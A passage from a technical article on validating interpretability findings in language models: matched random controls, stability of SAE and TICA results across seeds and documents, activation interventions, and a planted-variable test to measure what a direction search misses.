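The competitors should have the same variance as the candidate, because changing a high-variance direction usually disturbs the network more. This problem may also have affected the earlier comparison between principal components and Koopman modes. The analyst can draw random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, keep those whose variance is close to the candidate's, and push all of them by the same number of standard deviations. The analyst should also select the candidates on one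 set of documents and test them on another. If an analyst tried all 2,304 directions in Gemma and accepted any that beat 95% of their competitors, about 115 would pass by chance.

The search should give similar results when repeated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. EleutherAI found an overlap of about 53% in a related experiment, and SAEs with fewer features overlapped more. Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were still interpretable, so a plausible description doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

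TICA has no random seed to vary, so the analyst can test its stability by repeating it on different documents. Directions with similar timescales can rotate into each other, so the analyst should compare whole subspaces rather than single directions. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's main vector would overlap by about 0.7%, so an overlap of 30% would be far above chance, but most of the subspace would still not be shared. Coordinates have no common meaning across networks trained from different seeds, so there the analyst has to compare the values that each direction takes on the same text.

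### Interventions

Stability across repetitions is not enough either, because position in the document would also be stable. The decisive test is to intervene, as in the earlier example of adding a plant-biology direction while the model reads a recipe. This should leave grammar and formatting mostly unchanged. The changed activation should also stay within the range found in ordinary text, because an extreme value can disrupt the network whatever the direction represents.

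In a transformer, changing the direction at a single token may have little effect, because the model can still get the original topic from the rest of the text at later tokens. The analyst should therefore change it throughout a passage, as the researchers did in the negation experiment. When they intervened at every token, the network lost the effects of "not" and "extremely" but still added up positive and negative words.

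Together, these tests can distinguish several explanations for a slow direction:

| What the direction represents | Pairs from different documents | Untrained network | New documents | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic that the network learned to track | Correlation disappears | Weaker or absent | Same direction | Output moves to the new topic |
| A slow signal from the input that the network ignores | Correlation disappears | About as strong | Same direction | No more effect than matched directions |
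| Position in the document | Correlation remains | May be present | Same direction | No consistent change of topic |
| An accident of a small sample | Equally strong correlations appear | Equally strong correlations appear | Different direction | No more effect than matched directions |

These tests all start from directions that the search has already found, so they can't show what it missed. To estimate that, researchers could train a small network on artificial text with four planted variables: a lasting topic, a cue needed twenty tokens later, a negation that affects only the next few words, and a persistent formatting habit that predicts nothing. They could then count how many of the first three the search recovers and check whether it also returns the fourth.
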